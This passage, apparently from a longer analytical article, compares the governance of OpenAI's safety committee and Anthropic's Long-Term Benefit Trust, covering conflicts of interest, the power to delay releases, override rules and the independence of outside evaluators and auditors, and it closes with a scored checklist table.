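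The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This is some of the best public evidence that people outside management have slowed a release at any lab. Kolter did not give the dates or lengths of the two delays, so they could have lasted a few days and hardly mattered to the company, or lasted several weeks and hurt it badly.

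The committee's main weakness is that nearly the same people run the nonprofit and the company. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October, and in September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

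The other directors must look after both the charity and the business it controls. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

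Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, although all its members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company ensures safety. Under the California agreement, the company must supply any staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if they disagree. So the committee could probably get staff if that board insisted. But employees on loan from OpenAI may own shares in the company, so the committee would do better to hire some of its own staff.

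OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as "safety and security". Releasing a dangerous model clearly does. Refusing chips to a safety team probably should count too, as should continuing a test after a warning sign. A long compute contract looks like an ordinary business deal, but it can make a later delay much more expensive. If OpenAI's leaders decide which matters fall within the committee's remit, they can limit its power without overruling it.

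### What the OpenAI Foundation owns

The foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and close to $200 billion by September 2026. This stake creates an institutional conflict of interest. If an early release raised the company's value by 2%, the foundation would gain about $4 billion. By comparison, it said in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. If the foundation cared only about its endowment, it would accept the same 2% accident risk as the chief executive in the earlier example, despite its much larger stake.

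The foundation is a stockholder, so the mission-only rule should stop directors from counting this gain when they judge a model's safety. But a director could argue that a larger endowment would pay for more medical research and so benefit humanity, which is the mission. The committee could rule out this argument by stating in writing that it will ignore the endowment's value.

The foundation could also sell part of its stake and diversify, but it would have to keep its special Class N shares to retain its power to appoint the company's directors.

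### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, and its trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic", according to Anthropic (2026). The trustees are Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One of the trust's five seats was empty in late October, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

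The founders helped choose the original trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and all serve one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Trustees can depend on a company financially without owning its shares. A fixed fee set in advance would put little pressure on them, but one that management could raise or withhold would put more. The prospect of donations could also matter, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their fortunes and anyone who runs a charity might hope for some of the money. Shah runs a large charity, and although that isn't evidence that such a hope influences him, trustees' declarations should cover their employers as well as themselves.

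The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the directors it chose lacked a majority for part of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported on 7 October that one of the four seats had been vacant since May, so directors chosen by the trust held three of the six filled seats. Under the company's charter at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in that vote.

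The rule against owning shares covers the trustees, who do not vote on the board, but not the directors they choose. US companies commonly pay outside directors partly in stock. Two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A reviewer should therefore check the directors' holdings as well as the trustees'.

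### Whether the trust can stop a release

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Just before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Both accounts may be true, since the trustees do not run the company, but its safety policy requires their approval when the case for a release relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. Anthropic must also warn the trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

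For most releases, the trustees' strongest power is to replace directors. This is slow and drastic, and probably works better as a threat than as a way to get two more weeks of testing. A trust that learned about a problem on Monday would struggle to find new directors before a Friday launch.

Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos, an important model, for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But Amodei could have ordered it himself, so the delay alone does not show that the trustees were involved. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what the trustees asked for and when.

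### Who can overrule the trust

The founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes, so it normally decides who fills the three board seats the trust does not control. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

A large enough majority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this could leave the trust with little real power. The terms may have changed since then. As of 7 October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which loops thought must contain the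 rules for dissolving the trust.

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Non-founder employees receive a special class of shares with votes on limited matters, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as tie-breakers. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who stand to lose the most from an expensive delay can overrule the trustees.

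There is a good argument for such an override. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard warn, in a paper described by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, that directors appointed to protect a company's mission can harm both investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, on social questions. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales by the brand's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

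Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Fried thinks the attempt to remove him made OpenAI less safe. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode is an imperfect test of safety oversight. It does show that directors with no shares can lose to employees who have them. Many of those employees expected to sell shares in a deal the company was arranging.

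Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because trustees who know that investors can remove them will not go too far. The threat of removal protects investors better than it protects everyone else. In the earlier example, releasing a model early at a 1% accident risk was profitable for shareholders on average but bad for society. If the trustees blocked that release, shareholders would have a financial reason to overrule them even though the public would benefit from the block. A safer rule would require a court or public official to agree before shareholders could remove the trustees over a safety decision.

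OpenAI's arrangement comes closer to this. The company must tell California's attorney general in advance about any important change to the committee's authority, although advance notice is weaker than a veto. Fried said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for looser terms if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

### Who pays the outside assessors, and who edits their reports

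Outside assessors can give a committee a source of information other than management. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's four embedded assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

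Some redaction is reasonable, since a report might otherwise explain how to defeat a safeguard. A delay can do more damage, because a warning that appears a month after the launch comes too late to inform the decision to launch. The safety committee should therefore receive the full report at once, and the public version should mark every redaction.

METR has said it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Ownership ties can be less obvious than payments. In 2025 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, made a small investment in Goodfire, a startup that assesses OpenAI's models. OpenAI has procedures for disclosing such conflicts. US rules for financial auditors go further and ban them from owning shares in the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI assessors should also cover the lab's rivals and main suppliers.

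Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the labs may choose their auditors before they know exactly what those controls must include.

If each lab chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to write favorable reports to keep the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report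 falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment method mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model. But labs could easily pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the auditors.

### A checklist for judging a safety body

The table's scores for OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust are based on public evidence up to early December 2026. "Partly" means the body has some of the protection or has it only on paper.

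| Test | What to look for | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | Members, their families and their employers gain nothing from a launch | Partly: the foundation owns 26% of the company | Mostly: trustees own no shares, but fees and employers' ties need checking |
| Its own information | Test results reach the body without management choosing them | Partly: the chair sees all board papers, but the company writes many of them | Partly: advance notice of some actions |
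| Its own staff | Experts who work for the body and own no shares in the lab | No public sign of any | Unclear |
| Power to stop | The body can block a release directly and in time | Yes: it can halt releases and has formally requested two delays | Partly: approval of some releases, otherwise only through directors |
| Security against removal | People who would profit from a launch cannot dismiss or overrule the body | Partly: the nonprofit controls it, but most of the nonprofit's directors also run the company | Partly: trustees choose their successors, but shareholders can change the trust |
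| A public record | Dates, requests and outcomes of its interventions | No: the delays became known through court testimony | No |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one missing protection can make the others useless. A committee with no shares and full power to stop a release can do little if nobody tells it about a failed test. OpenAI's committee is currently the stronger check on a particular release, because it can act directly and has done so. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separated from the company's money but less directly involved in release decisions.

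Gaps in the public record would be the easiest weakness to fix. Each body could publish a quarterly list of the delays and safeguards it requested, how long the company took to respond, and whether the company complied. The list could omit details that would help an attacker and still give the date and outcome of each request.
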